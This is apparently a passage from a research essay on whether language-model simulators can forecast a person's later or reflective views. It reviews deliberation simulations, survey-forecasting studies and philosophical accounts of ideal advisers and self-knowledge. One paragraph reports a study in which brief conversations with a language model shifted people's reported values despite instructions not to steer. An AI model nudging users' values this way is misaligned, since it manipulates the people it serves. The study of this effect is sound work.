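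To test whether persuasion explained the changes, the researchers ran a control in which the same agents made the same number of speeches, but each could see only its own earlier ones. Between 39% and 44% still changed sides, and for five of the six models the rooms ended up with almost the same average split as before. Asking the agents again without any speeches changed between 5% and 30% of their answers.

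Simulated surveys can avoid the spurious opinion change that Bang and colleagues found, though. With their own method, simulated people crossed the midpoint of the scale in 7.4% of repeated answers, compared with 8.1% for real people.

In the Korean study, about half of the GPT-6-sol agents switched sides, but the share fell to 1% or less when the prompt included a line reminding them which side they had started on. So a developer could make a simulated Ana quite likely to change her mind, or almost certain not to, by leaving out or including that line, without learning anything new about her.

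The researchers then simulated the real citizen panel on the halted construction of two nuclear reactors. They built 498 agents from the age, sex, province, occupation and party in respondents' first-wave records. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and discussed them in groups of six. The table shows the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

| | At first | After information | After discussion | After speeches nobody else saw | After discussion, with a reminder of the real first answer |
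|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real panel** | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

Predicting no change from the first survey would have missed the final result by 2.2 points. After discussion, the models missed it by 10 to 29 points, and all six had a majority for halting construction. Much of the error came from inaccurate starting points. DeepSeek-V4.1 moved by +1.9 points, almost exactly as far as the panel did, but it started 28 points too low. The similar movement may have been luck, since Qwen 3.8 Flash moved by −46 points.

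Reminding the agents of each person's real first answer reduced the errors to between 5 and 16 points, mostly because the agents stayed on the side that answer gave. This is still worse than predicting no change, but it is the result from only one panel. Views in another panel might have moved by 20 points, and predicting no change would then have been badly wrong.

Many panel members also changed their answers, even though the total stayed stable. At first, 35.8% of the panel were undecided, and by the end only 3.3% were. If nobody who already had a view switched sides, about 64% of those who made up their minds chose to resume. It would be impressive if a simulator could predict which side each undecided person would choose, but outsiders can't test this because the organisers did not release individual answers from the later surveys.

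Discussion may have added so little because the agents discounted what other participants told them. The researchers showed each agent an argument against its position and varied only the stated source. Among GPT-6-sol agents, 93% switched sides when the argument was attributed to their own earlier statement, 75% when no source was given, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant.

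Claude Haiku 5.5 is still current, but OpenAI has replaced GPT-6-sol with GPT-6.2 Sol, and GPT-4.1-mini is several generations old. All six models ran with reasoning off. The real panel had three days of talks, questions and moderated discussion. The strongest models, with reasoning on and richer information about each person, might do better.

Reasoning doesn't always help, though. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 group discussions of a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started from a real participant's answer. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51% ended in full agreement. Simulations of those groups did so 85% of the time without reasoning and 96% with it. When Shao replaced the symbols on the cards with neutral words, 74% of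 the simulated groups that used reasoning agreed on a wrong answer.

Shao's agents did influence one another, at least without reasoning. Hiding the other agents' messages cut full agreement from 87% to 31% without reasoning, and only from 100% to 91% with it. So the failure in the Korean study may not apply to every kind of discussion. But both of Shao's versions used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an older model than the one in the Korean study, and a puzzle with a right answer is quite different from a question about values.

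### Changes in whole populations

A forecast of a population's views can succeed even if the forecaster doesn't know which people will change theirs. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four models how people in 40 countries would have answered ten questions from the World Values Survey in particular years between about 1999 and 2023. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, all of which now have successors. Their answers weren't real forecasts, because the models could have read about the results during training.

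The researchers placed each country on a map with two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with security to a concern with tolerance and self-expression. A change in a country's values is then an arrow on this map, with a direction and a length.

The models predicted a direction of change within 90° of the actual one for 83–92% of countries, and within 45° for 50–69%. Random guesses would be that close for 50% and 25% of countries. But most countries moved towards secular values and self-expression, so a model could do well by predicting that shift for every country.

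The arrows were also too short. For the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction, the median arrow covered between 45% and 68% of the real distance, depending on the model. This can still be better than predicting no change. Suppose a country moved by 1 unit, and a model moves it by 0.6 units in a direction 37° off. Measured from the country's real starting point, the model misses by

√(1² + 0.6² − 2 × 1 × 0.6 × cos 37°) ≈ 0.63

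which is a skill score of 0.37. The advantage depends on there being a steady trend to find, however, and the researchers picked out these ten countries by looking at what had happened. In the four countries that hardly moved, every model predicted more movement than there was.

To test whether the models predicted when views changed, Daryani and colleagues shuffled each model's arrows between periods. If a country became more tolerant in one period and less religious in the next, a model that predicted this sequence should fit worse after the shuffle. The order shouldn't matter if the model predicted only the general trend. They measured fit by the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which ranges from −1 to 1. Keeping the arrows in the right order improved the cosine by 0.12 for Gemini, 0.09 for Claude, 0.05 for GPT and almost nothing for Qwen, and only Gemini's improvement held up in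 every check.

Six countries had clearly reversed direction, so the four models had 24 chances to reproduce a reversal. They succeeded four times. In one near miss, Claude had Zimbabwe reverse at the right time but move only 19% as far as it actually did.

A simulator that predicts Ana will rate animals' interests at 8 in ten years may be applying a trend of this kind. Even if the trend continues, it describes an average, and a half-point rise in the average would be a poor reason to expect one person's rating to rise by three points.

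Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, divided people in China and the United States into 51 groups by sex, age, education and income, and used language models to predict each group's most common answers in the latest survey wave. For the Chinese groups, Qwen3-14B, without further training, scored 59.8 out of 100 from the group's description alone. Adding the group's answer from the previous wave raised the score to 67.3, and adding three relevant news events raised it to 72.2. With three random events instead, the score fell to 49.6, well below the score with no events. The model seems to have predicted change whenever it was given news, relevant or not.

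Pi and colleagues don't compare these scores with the score from copying the previous answer. A group's most common answer can stay the same while many of its members change theirs, so copying might do very well, and some of the gain from the earlier answers may come from copying them. The study's models, which also included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, are now old.

### Whether simulators inherit people's mistakes

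Language models learn from what people write, and people write a lot about how they expect to feel and behave. A model asked how Ana would feel two months after a break-up might therefore describe the feelings people usually predict rather than the ones they later report. It might also repeat mistaken predictions from her interview. If she told the interviewer she would speak up about a mistreated animal, the simulator might say so too, even if she would actually stay silent.

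But people also write about how things turned out, and psychologists have written about how this differs from what people expected. In the break-up study, students predicted that their happiness after a break-up would be about 3.9 out of 7, and those who had recently separated reported 5.4. A model that weighted expectations at 80% and reports at 20% would answer 4.2. With the weights reversed, it would answer 5.1, which is much closer to the reported happiness than the students' prediction was. We can't tell which of these answers to expect just from knowing that models learn from text.

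A study of health behaviour offers some evidence that people and models fail at the same predictions. Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, used records from four digital programmes, three for people preparing to quit smoking and one for mental well-being. Human raters and five language models read about an imaginary user who received feedback from a human coach, then predicted how much effort the user would make and what state the user would be in next. One such user felt confident but thought preparing to quit was unimportant.

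The best models were generally about as accurate as the raters, though the raters better predicted the next state in two programmes. Both were much less accurate than the records allowed. With between 40 and 200 real observations for each kind of support, simple estimates were more accurate than all the models and the raters. For one smoking programme, the raters predicted effort less accurately than if they had given the average every time.

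Albers and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the gap between imagining behaviour and carrying it out, rather than to anything specific to language models. That is plausible, but equal accuracy doesn't show that models and people make the same mistakes. If a user's real effort is 5 out of 10, a rater who predicts 7 and a model that predicts 3 are equally inaccurate, but in opposite directions. If models and people erred in the same direction on the same cases, that would be evidence that models inherit people's mistakes. The raters were also predicting other people, so the study provides little evidence about self-prediction. It tested small open models (the best was usually Llama 3.3 70B) that are now well out of date.

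The no-change forecast was worse than every model at predicting the next state in the well-being programme. The state was how tired people were and whether they had completed the previous day's challenge, which can change daily. Assuming no change is a much weaker forecast for tiredness than for values.

There is better evidence that models rely on how people talk. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being (2025)* compared models' estimates of life satisfaction with survey data and found that the estimates were often based on similarities in wording. When the researchers gave Claude a general fact about life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa, its estimates for that region improved, but its estimates for Latin America changed too.

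We found no study that compares a model's forecasts of feelings with what people later felt, which would test whether the model reproduces the impact bias or corrects it. The closest is *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), which asked ten models how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). When Gemini 3 Flash rated one amount at a time, its ratings averaged about +38 for wins of up to £2 and about −10 for losses of the same size.

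The models were rating their own supposed feelings about money nobody had won, not predicting a person's feelings. As predictions, the ratings would look severely exaggerated, since hardly anyone would be that happy about winning £2. The ratings also depended on how the amounts were presented. When two of the models were shown all the amounts together, their ratings became almost proportional to the money, and the extra weight on gains disappeared or reversed.

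Marks and Vollberg suggest that the emphasis on gains may come from language, in which positive emotion words are more common than negative ones. The emphasis also appeared in a model trained only to predict text. If Marks and Vollberg are right, models inherit a bias in how people write, which differs from the bias in how people forecast. The assistant professors in the tenure study exaggerated the effect of failure more than that of success. Most of the ten models now have successors.

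### The comparison that is missing

We also found no study that compares a person's own forecast with a simulator's forecast of the same later outcome. Researchers could run one with existing data, such as the MIDUS panel, in which adults forecast their later life satisfaction and eventually reported it. They could build a simulator of each person from their other answers at the time of the forecast and have it predict the later rating. The simulator should be more accurate than repeating the person's present rating, since that already predicted the later rating better than the person's own forecast did.

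Testing this for values would require a similar panel. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs? (2026)*, which describes simulating people over time as unsolved, includes a forecasting task based on another American panel, with six waves of interviews between 1986 and 2019. Such data can test a simulator, but comparing its forecasts with people's own would require a panel that also collected those forecasts.

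Testing predictions of people's reflective views would require arranging for them to reflect. Suppose researchers recruit 600 people, interview them at length and have them rate the importance of animals' interests twice, a week apart. Everyone sees a reading list and gives a probability for each rating they might choose after a month of study. The researchers then randomly assign 400 of them to do the month of reading and discussion, while the other 200 carry on as normal. Afterwards, all 600 give the same rating twice more. The ratings from the 200 show how much answers change without the reading and discussion.

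The simulator would get the interview, the first two ratings and the reading list, and would make its forecasts before the month began. It should make each forecast twice, first without seeing the person's own forecast and then with it. The reading should be new enough that the model has not learned how people responded to it.

The researchers would then score Ana's forecast, the simulator's forecast and three simple baselines on the same scale. The first baseline would repeat the average of her first two ratings, the second would add the other participants' average change to it, and the third would correct Ana's own forecast for the errors that the others typically made. If the gap between the simulator's absolute error and the person's had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across people, the average gap across 400 participants would have a standard error of 0.075. The experiment could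 then reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 points on the nine-point scale.

The simulator's second forecast, made after seeing Ana's prediction, may be more useful than its first. If the second is more accurate, Ana knew something about how she would change that the interview had missed. If it is less accurate, the simulator gave her prediction too much weight, which would be direct evidence that it can adopt a person's mistake.

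## Whether a simulator should be excused for what the person could not do

Suppose Ana completes the month of study and ends up at 4. She had predicted 6 and her simulator had predicted 7, so both got the direction wrong and the simulator missed by more. Its developer could defend it like this:

1. Ana has the best access to whatever will determine her later views.
2. So we can't expect anyone else to predict them better than she does.
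3. People predict their later views poorly.
4. It is unreasonable to require more of a predictor than we can expect of it.
5. Therefore, a simulator need not be more accurate than the person it simulates.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 4 alone, but premise 3 makes it very useful to the developer. If people predicted their later views well, a simulator that only had to match their accuracy would still have to be good.

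### Why the argument is tempting

Ana remembers conversations that no interviewer asked about, and she knows whether she intends to read the books or skim them. The experiment by Pohl and colleagues suggests that such knowledge is hard to replace with outside information. Changes in people's opinions after they read the comments had almost no detectable relationship with their age, education or personality, and depended mainly on their first opinion, the topic and how familiar they were with it. The models could not predict that first opinion from the rest of the profile, so it had to come from the person.

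A language model also learns about people's inner lives largely from what they write about themselves, so it may repeat their mistakes.

Ana is also the only one who can report how much animals' interests matter to her, whereas a camera can record whether she helps to pick up spilled puzzle pieces. Even her report is imperfect evidence because, as Railton points out, merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to change the preferences one expresses.

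A developer with records of people's forecasts and later answers can correct the typical forecasting mistake, which partly addresses the worry about self-reports. The later answers are self-reports too, but people didn't have that evidence when they made their forecasts.

### Access and accuracy

Premise 1 is true of Ana's memories and intentions, but her later view also has causes outside her. In the deliberative poll for which Goyal and colleagues had transcripts, the support that people in a room expressed for the proposal was a better predictor of how opinion in that room changed than how novel or well justified their statements were. Before she meets her group, Ana can't know how much support it will express, but an organiser who has surveyed everyone in the room can make a reasonable guess.

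Ana may not know how she responds to other people, although the developer could reply that she at least knows that. In the puzzle-piece experiment, people foresaw how being in a group would affect others but not how it would affect themselves.

Even if premise 1 is true, premise 2 doesn't follow, because Ana could have the best access to the information and still use it poorly. Her poor predictions support premise 2 only if the information is too limited for anyone to do better. Some of the evidence suggests that people use it poorly instead. In the voting study, strangers predicted the students' turnout far better than the students did, although the strangers knew much less about them.

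Lack of information can't explain every failure of a simulator either. All six simulated panels in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* took the opposite side from the real panel. When the researchers asked the same models directly what the real panel had recommended, without a person to imitate, all six answered correctly. The models had probably read about the result in training, so their correct answers weren't forecasts, but they show that the models had the answer when their simulated panels got it wrong.

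The developer could fairly object that a vote is not a reflective view. But nobody has yet compared people's forecasts of their own reflective views with other people's forecasts of those views, so premise 2 is untested in the case where the developer needs it.

The same is true of premise 3, for the same reason. *DeliberationBench* (2026) gives some idea of how wrong people would be if they predicted no change in their opinions after something much shorter than a month of study. People discussed policy questions with language models, and their opinions moved by an average of 0.94 points on one set of questions and 1.30 points on another, on a scale from 0 to 10. Whether an error of about one point is "poor" depends on what the forecast is for.

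### What inability excuses

The argument uses "expect" to mean both "predict" and "require". In premise 2, it is a prediction about how well others will do. But we often require more than we think likely, and this can be fair. Regulators, for example, require a new drug to work, although most candidate drugs fail. Premise 4 is more plausible if it means that we shouldn't require the impossible. Premise 2 would then have to say that nobody could predict Ana better than she does, and the voting study is a reason to doubt that.

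Even if nobody could have foreseen Ana's 4, whether anyone is to blame for the error is a separate question from whether the forecast was good enough to use, and premise 4 conflates them.

An engineer designing a footbridge for a new park may have no way to find out how many people will crowd onto it. If it collapses under a crowd that nobody could have predicted, perhaps we shouldn't blame her for failing to predict it, but the bridge was still unsafe. Not knowing the load was a reason to build in a large margin, to limit how many people could cross at once or, if neither was possible, to keep the bridge closed.

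Similarly, if neither Ana nor anyone else can predict her reflective view, that is a reason not to rely on anyone's prediction of it. People who want to act on her reflective view could arrange for her to do the reading. Otherwise, they could act on her present view in a way they can reverse later.

The excuse also covers less than the developer may hope. We can forgive the engineer for not knowing the load, but not for certifying that the bridge is safe when she is aware that she doesn't know it. Similarly, a developer who can't predict people's views in ten years does nothing wrong by failing to predict them. But language models are weak at modelling how things change over time, according to *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, and a developer who knows this and still gives clients an unqualified 8 for Ana's view in ten years is responsible for that forecast.

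Premise 4 is right about targets. In the example with eight arguments in an unknown order, even the best possible forecaster could predict Ana's final view at most 39% of the time, so it would be silly to punish a developer for missing a target of 80%. But someone can still reasonably require 80% reliability before acting on a forecast, and in this case that means they shouldn't act on any forecast.

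When a decision can't wait, as when Ana is unconscious and her doctors must choose a treatment, the best available guess may be good enough simply because it is the best available. Ana's inability to predict her own views still doesn't justify using the simulator. The doctors should compare it with the other guides they have, such as what she has said in the past and what her relatives think she would want.

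### When the person's failure raises the standard

On some theories of what is good for a person, people's inability to predict themselves is a reason to demand more of a simulator. In Railton's version, we imagine A+, a version of a person A who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited imagination and flawless reasoning about how to achieve his aims. Railton holds that what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position.

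The definition uses A+'s advice rather than his wishes for himself because the two men need different things. A may badly need more information, for instance, while A+ already has all of it.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, which people often can't detect by introspection, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

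A simulator that imitated Lonnie perfectly would ask for milk. Lonnie might also say "milk" when asked what he would want if he knew all the facts, and a simulator that was only as accurate as Lonnie would do no better. He wouldn't need a simulator if he could already tell what his adviser would say. The worse he is at predicting that advice, the more he could gain from a better predictor and the less reason he has to settle for one that only matches his accuracy.

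A simulator that is no more accurate than Ana could still improve on her forecast if it made different mistakes and the two forecasts were averaged. Suppose both have a typical error of 2 points and no average bias. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of 2/√2, or about 1.4 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the typical error is 2 × √((1 + 0.9)/2), or about 1.95 points, which is barely better than Ana's forecast alone. A simulator that relied on Ana's own account of how she changes her mind would probably be closer to the second case.

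Railton's theory also suggests that Ana isn't always the only source of evidence. He expects people to do better, on the whole, when what they want matches what is good for them. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, wants clear fluids, drinks them and recovers, while Lonnie stays listless. So we could check a simulator's advice partly by how well people do when they follow it.

But this definition covers only what is good for a person. It could apply to whether Ana should take a job at a dairy, but not to her rating of animals' interests, which is a moral view. If she changed that rating and was happier afterwards, her happiness would hardly show that the new rating was right.

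### Whether such an adviser could exist

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that this whole approach is unworkable. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) raises similar objections.

One objection is that nobody could know what every possible life is like. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of an adviser comparing all the first kisses she might have had. She would need to know what each was like, but after a few of them she could no longer experience the next as somebody who had never kissed anyone.

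Rosati's version is about character. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating each life takes a different sort of person. To appreciate both, an adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no settled personality with which to prefer either. Ana's adviser would have a similar problem comparing a life of raising pigs with a life of campaigning against pig farms.

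*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong by crazy88 and a co-author, sets out Sobel's objections to the idea that the adviser could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. Remembering a life after living hundreds of others may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. Sobel also worried that someone used to such perfection might conclude that an ordinary person would be better off dead.

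In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky questions whether living a life makes someone the best judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, and he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him some.

The post points out that an adviser can be useful as evidence of what is good for Ana even if she fails as a definition of it. A definition has to give a clear answer in every case, whereas evidence only has to be informative. The post suggests simulating many versions of a person, each developed differently, and letting them vote. None of them would have lived every life, but their votes might still be evidence of what is good for that person.

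The other main objection is about authority. Rosati argues that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about, and a fully informed version of her might care about different things. In Norlin's analogy, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would want her to. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) gives the example of an adviser who converts to a religion. If the facts permit the conversion but don't require it, the actual person may have no good reason to follow.

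Rosati isn't sure how strong this objection is. According to Shemmer, she allows that the adviser's view might carry authority if it addresses the concerns that made the person seek better information. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to her related argument that the theory ignores people's ideals about who they want to be. He counts those ideals among a person's motives. If Ana wants to be someone who follows the evidence, she already has a reason to listen to a better-informed version of herself.

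A person's fully informed selves may also give conflicting advice. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, imagines someone called Greenie, who wants friends, interesting work and a healthy environment. One fully informed Greenie might be a marine biologist and another a violent eco-terrorist, and each would be appalled by the other's advice. Horne thinks the actual Greenie gets to decide which of them to listen to. Railton, who saw a version of this problem, suggested building up to full information through many small changes in belief, each with a fairly predictable effect on what the person wants. He admitted that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the final result, which he called "a big 'if'".

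These objections don't help the developer. If there is no fact about what a fully informed Ana would say, then no answer is correct, and the simulator's 8 can't be excused as an understandable error. If different fully informed versions of Ana would disagree, a single number hides that disagreement.

But the objections also weaken the case for demanding more of a simulator than Ana can do, since no simulator can be better than she is at predicting the advice of somebody who couldn't exist. That case is strongest for modest kinds of reflection. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to advisers who know everything about their options, and that Rosati might accept an adviser who knows all that the person is capable of knowing. A month of reading involves far less than that, and somebody can arrange it and see what happens. Sobel still wrote in 2009 that theories based on informed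 desires were the most plausible available.

### Relative and absolute standards

"Better than Ana" is a relative standard because it compares one forecast with another. An absolute standard requires the error to be small enough for a particular use, however well anyone else forecasts.

Doing better than the person's own forecast can be an easy test for a simulator. In the study by Harris and Busseri, people's forecasts of their life satisfaction had about 1.55 times the squared error of a no-change forecast, which repeats their present answers. A simulator with 1.3 times that forecast's squared error would have been more accurate than the people but still less accurate than repeating their answers. Where people's own forecasts are this bad, a simulator should at least have to beat the no-change forecast.

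An absolute standard can be too easy as well. In Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, the researchers examined predictions that GPT-4, now a very old model, had made for 70 survey experiments. A common test of such predictions is whether the simulated effect is reliably within some margin of the effect in real people. Shao and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 standard deviations and also tested a forecast that every effect would be zero. The zero forecast passes whenever

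|b| + 1.645 × SE < margin

where b is the effect measured in people and SE is its standard error. It passed for 72 of the 156 effects they examined. GPT-4 passed for only 58, and the zero forecast also passed for 42 of those.

GPT-4's predictions did contain information, though the number of passes alone did not show it. GPT-4 passed for 16 effects where the zero forecast failed, compared with an expected 1.6 for an equally noisy simulation that ignored the experimental treatment. Its skill score against the zero forecast was 0.10, and rose to 0.66 when the researchers rescaled its predictions using data from the other studies.

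The same thing could happen with Ana's month of study. Suppose 200 people do the reading, their average rating rises by 0.2 points, and the standard error is 0.1. A developer has promised to predict the average change to within half a point. A forecast of no change would pass, since 0.2 + 1.645 × 0.1 is about 0.36, below the half-point limit. The simulator might pass too, but that wouldn't show that it could predict the effect of the reading, and the client could have made the no-change forecast without paying for a simulator.

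A simulator therefore has to be accurate enough for its intended use and more accurate than simpler, cheaper forecasts. Shao and colleagues recommend choosing the acceptable margin of error in advance, based on that use. The human data also have to be precise enough to test whether the simulator falls within that margin. With a standard error of 0.1, nobody could show that a simulator was within 0.1 points of the true average, because 1.645 × 0.1 is already more than 0.1.

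### Two uses of a forecast about Ana

Suppose the simulator shows Ana its forecast of 7 before the month begins. Its explanation is that she told the interviewer she avoids films about farming, which may mean she already suspects she would object to what she saw. Ana replies that she avoids them because she can't stand the sight of blood. The forecast may be wrong, but the explanation has made her think about why she avoids the films.

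If the purpose is to prompt Ana's own thinking, the simulator needn't be more accurate than she is. A forecast as poor as hers can be useful if it contains a consideration she had missed. The developer's conclusion is right in this case because Ana still decides what she thinks and can reject a forecast that makes no sense to her, not because she predicts herself badly.

It matters more whether the simulator pushes Ana towards a particular answer. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that talking with a language model for at most ten minutes shifted people's reported values towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, compared with a control condition with a non-interactive AI. The researchers' instructions to the model mentioned no values and told it to leave the recommendation to the participant. The effect had weakened by the next task, but someone who recorded Ana's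 values straight after such a conversation might also record the model's influence.

Other results are more reassuring. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected on a policy question with an AI's guidance before discussing it in a group. Their opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points between the start and end of the study, compared with 0.76 and 0.79 in the two comparison groups, and the direction of the changes didn't differ either. This suggests that the AI didn't steer people much overall, though it doesn't show whether their thinking improved.

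A forecast can also make itself come true. If Ana sees a 7 and drifts towards it, the simulator will look accurate. Researchers could test for this by running each person's simulator several times, then showing the highest forecast to a random half of people and the lowest to the rest. Suppose the two forecasts differ by 2 points on average. A difference of 0.1 between the groups' final ratings would mean the forecast has little influence, while a difference of a whole point would mean people are copying it more than thinking about it. *DeliberationBench* suggests also comparing the changes that conversations with AI produce with the changes in real deliberative polls on the same questions.

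Now suppose a city council wants to know whether residents would support a ban on battery cages if they studied the subject. The council counts a rating of 6 or more as support. Instead of paying for the month of study, it records the simulator's 7 as Ana's answer.

Ana can't reject the forecast here, so its accuracy matters much more. Suppose earlier tests found that the simulator's errors are bell-shaped, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that the errors in people's own forecasts follow the same pattern with a standard deviation of 2. When the simulator predicts 7, there is about a 16% chance that the person would end up at 5 or below. When people predict 6 for themselves, as Ana did, the chance is about 40%. Although the simulator is more accurate than Ana, a 16% chance of being wrong in this way would make its forecast a poor substitute for giving her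 the books and asking her, if the decision affected her personally.

Ana is also a difficult case because she starts at the midpoint, where a one-point change can put her on a different side. One of the noisier simulators that Bang and colleagues tested crossed the midpoint about twice as often as real people did when asked again. If the council used such a simulator, Ana's vote might depend on which run it used.

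If the simulator's random errors were independent, they would add only about 1.5/√1000, or 0.05 points, of error to the average for a thousand residents. The council could then use a simulator that was too inaccurate for Ana alone. But averaging reduces only random errors, and the assumption of no average bias is generous. In the study of the Korean panel, the models usually identified which of two groups was more in favour of resuming construction when the real gap was over five percentage points. But their estimates of each group's support were wrong by 10 to 32 points on average, and a larger sample wouldn't have fixed that.

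In the example that began this section, Ana ended up at 4, so the council would have counted her as supporting a ban she opposed. The developer could truthfully reply that Ana had predicted 6 and would have made the same mistake. That might be a good answer to a charge of carelessness, but it would not give the council a reason to keep the simulator's 7 in its records, or to use the simulator for the next resident without first testing it on people who had completed the month.

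## Forecasting a view and having the authority to settle it

When someone asks Ana what she will think about animals in ten years, her answer of 5 may partly be a decision not to become someone who cares less. A simulator can also predict a 5, but it can't make that decision for her.

### Predicting an attitude and making up one's mind

The philosopher Richard Moran based a theory of self-knowledge on this difference in his 2001 book *Authority and Estrangement*. *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (Moran, 2004) distinguishes theoretical questions about one's own mind from deliberative ones. "What do I feel about him?" is theoretical if I answer it by discovering a feeling I already have. "What do I think about our chances of getting there on time?" is deliberative if I answer it by considering the traffic and reaching a conclusion.

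People usually answer questions about their own beliefs in the second way, which Moran calls transparency. If an interviewer asks Ana whether she believes that hens feel pain, she thinks about hens, not about herself. This would be a strange way to find out what someone else believes, but Moran argues that it works for Ana because her reasons determine what she believes. By weighing them, she both makes up her mind and learns what she thinks. This also gives her an authority over the answer that even an accurate observer lacks. If she said "hens feel pain, but I don't believe they do", she would be describing her own belief as if it were someone else's.

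Ana can answer the question about ten years from now in either of these ways. As an observer, she might note that her parents grew less sentimental about animals with age and that she takes after them. Or she might think about animals, conclude that 5 is right, and expect to go on thinking so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, Victoria McGeer holds that people who say they have an attitude commit themselves to behaving accordingly, and that they can predict their own behaviour extremely well because they can make their predictions come true. If Ana says she will still care about animals, she can make her behaviour match by turning down the job at the dairy.

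Suppose the simulator also predicts 5, based on evidence about people like Ana, so the two forecasts are equally accurate. If Ana later notices that she has slipped to 3, the simulator's forecast was simply wrong, but she can treat the change as a lapse and think again. A developer can include her resolve in the simulator's data, and probably should, since people who intend to keep a view may be more likely to keep it. The simulator would then use her resolve as evidence, as a friend might, without itself being committed to the view.

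Researchers could measure how much resolve affects people's later views by randomly assigning them to three equal groups. The first would forecast their later rating, the second would say what rating they intend to stand by, and the third would be asked neither question. If the second group's views changed least, some of people's apparent skill at predicting themselves would come from keeping their word.

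Resolve is less relevant to the month of study, because Moran denies that people can adopt beliefs at will and Ana can't weigh arguments she hasn't read. If she resolved today to finish at 6 whatever she read, she would be refusing to reflect. Her 6 is therefore only a forecast, with no more authority than the simulator's 7. Ana will have the authority to settle the question only after she has done the reading.

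### Objections to Moran's picture

The philosopher Jane Heal objects that factors beyond our control form much of our minds. Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, agrees that people don't reason their way to most of their beliefs. He claims only that they sometimes can, and that they have this special authority only to the extent that their reasons determine what they think. That seems a fair reply, but it leaves open how often this happens. If Ana's 5 came mainly from her upbringing and her mood that morning, an outsider with good records might explain it better than she could.

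Another objection is that thinking about a question may create a belief instead of revealing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who, when asked whether she believes there will be a third world war, thinks about geopolitics and forms an opinion on the spot. Moran can accept this, since he is describing how people make up their minds, but it is a problem for anyone who builds simulators from interviews. Ana may have had no view on battery cages until the interviewer brought them up.

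In *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, Gertler defends the rival position that self-knowledge rests on empirical justification. If Gertler is right, Ana's advantage over a simulator may just be that she has better evidence, and a simulator could in principle overcome that advantage.

In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) accepts that "will I do it?" and "should I do it?" are different questions, which people answer with different reasons. But she rejects the idea, which goes back to Kant, that people have to leave one point of view to take up the other. Suppose neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you that at lunchtime they will make you decide to go for a walk. You may be certain that you will go, but being certain doesn't make you go. You still have to decide to, and you can do so while remembering what they told you.

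In her more ordinary example, a woman's best friend is sure that the woman will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend and believes it too, but she hasn't yet come to see the reasons for adopting, as her friend expects she will. She doesn't need to set the prediction aside while she decides. Similarly, Ana could believe the simulator's 7 and still make up her own mind about animals. She would be mistaken to think that she had already made up her mind because the simulator gave a 7.

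People can also use a forecast as an excuse. Hieronymi discusses Pierre, a character invented by the philosopher Stephen White, who expects to betray a friend's secret eventually and so tells it now to impress a popular crowd. In another version, Pierre tells the secret now because he would otherwise let it out when it would do more damage. He makes the same prediction about himself in both versions, but he profits from his own weakness only in the first. Ana would be reasoning like Pierre in the first version if the simulator predicted that she would care less about animals in ten years, and she took a job she now thinks is wrong because her scruples would fade anyway.

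### Forecasts that change people's choices

People can keep a prediction separate from a decision, but being told a prediction can still affect what they choose. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) asked 754 people in the United States and Britain how much of 200 points, worth £2, they would give to a stranger. A statistical model used details such as age, gender and income to predict whether each person would give up to 25%, between 25% and 50%, or more. People who saw their prediction gave 31.5% on average, compared with 35.8% for people who were told they would not get one. Seeing the prediction did not significantly change how far the amounts people gave fell outside the predicted range.

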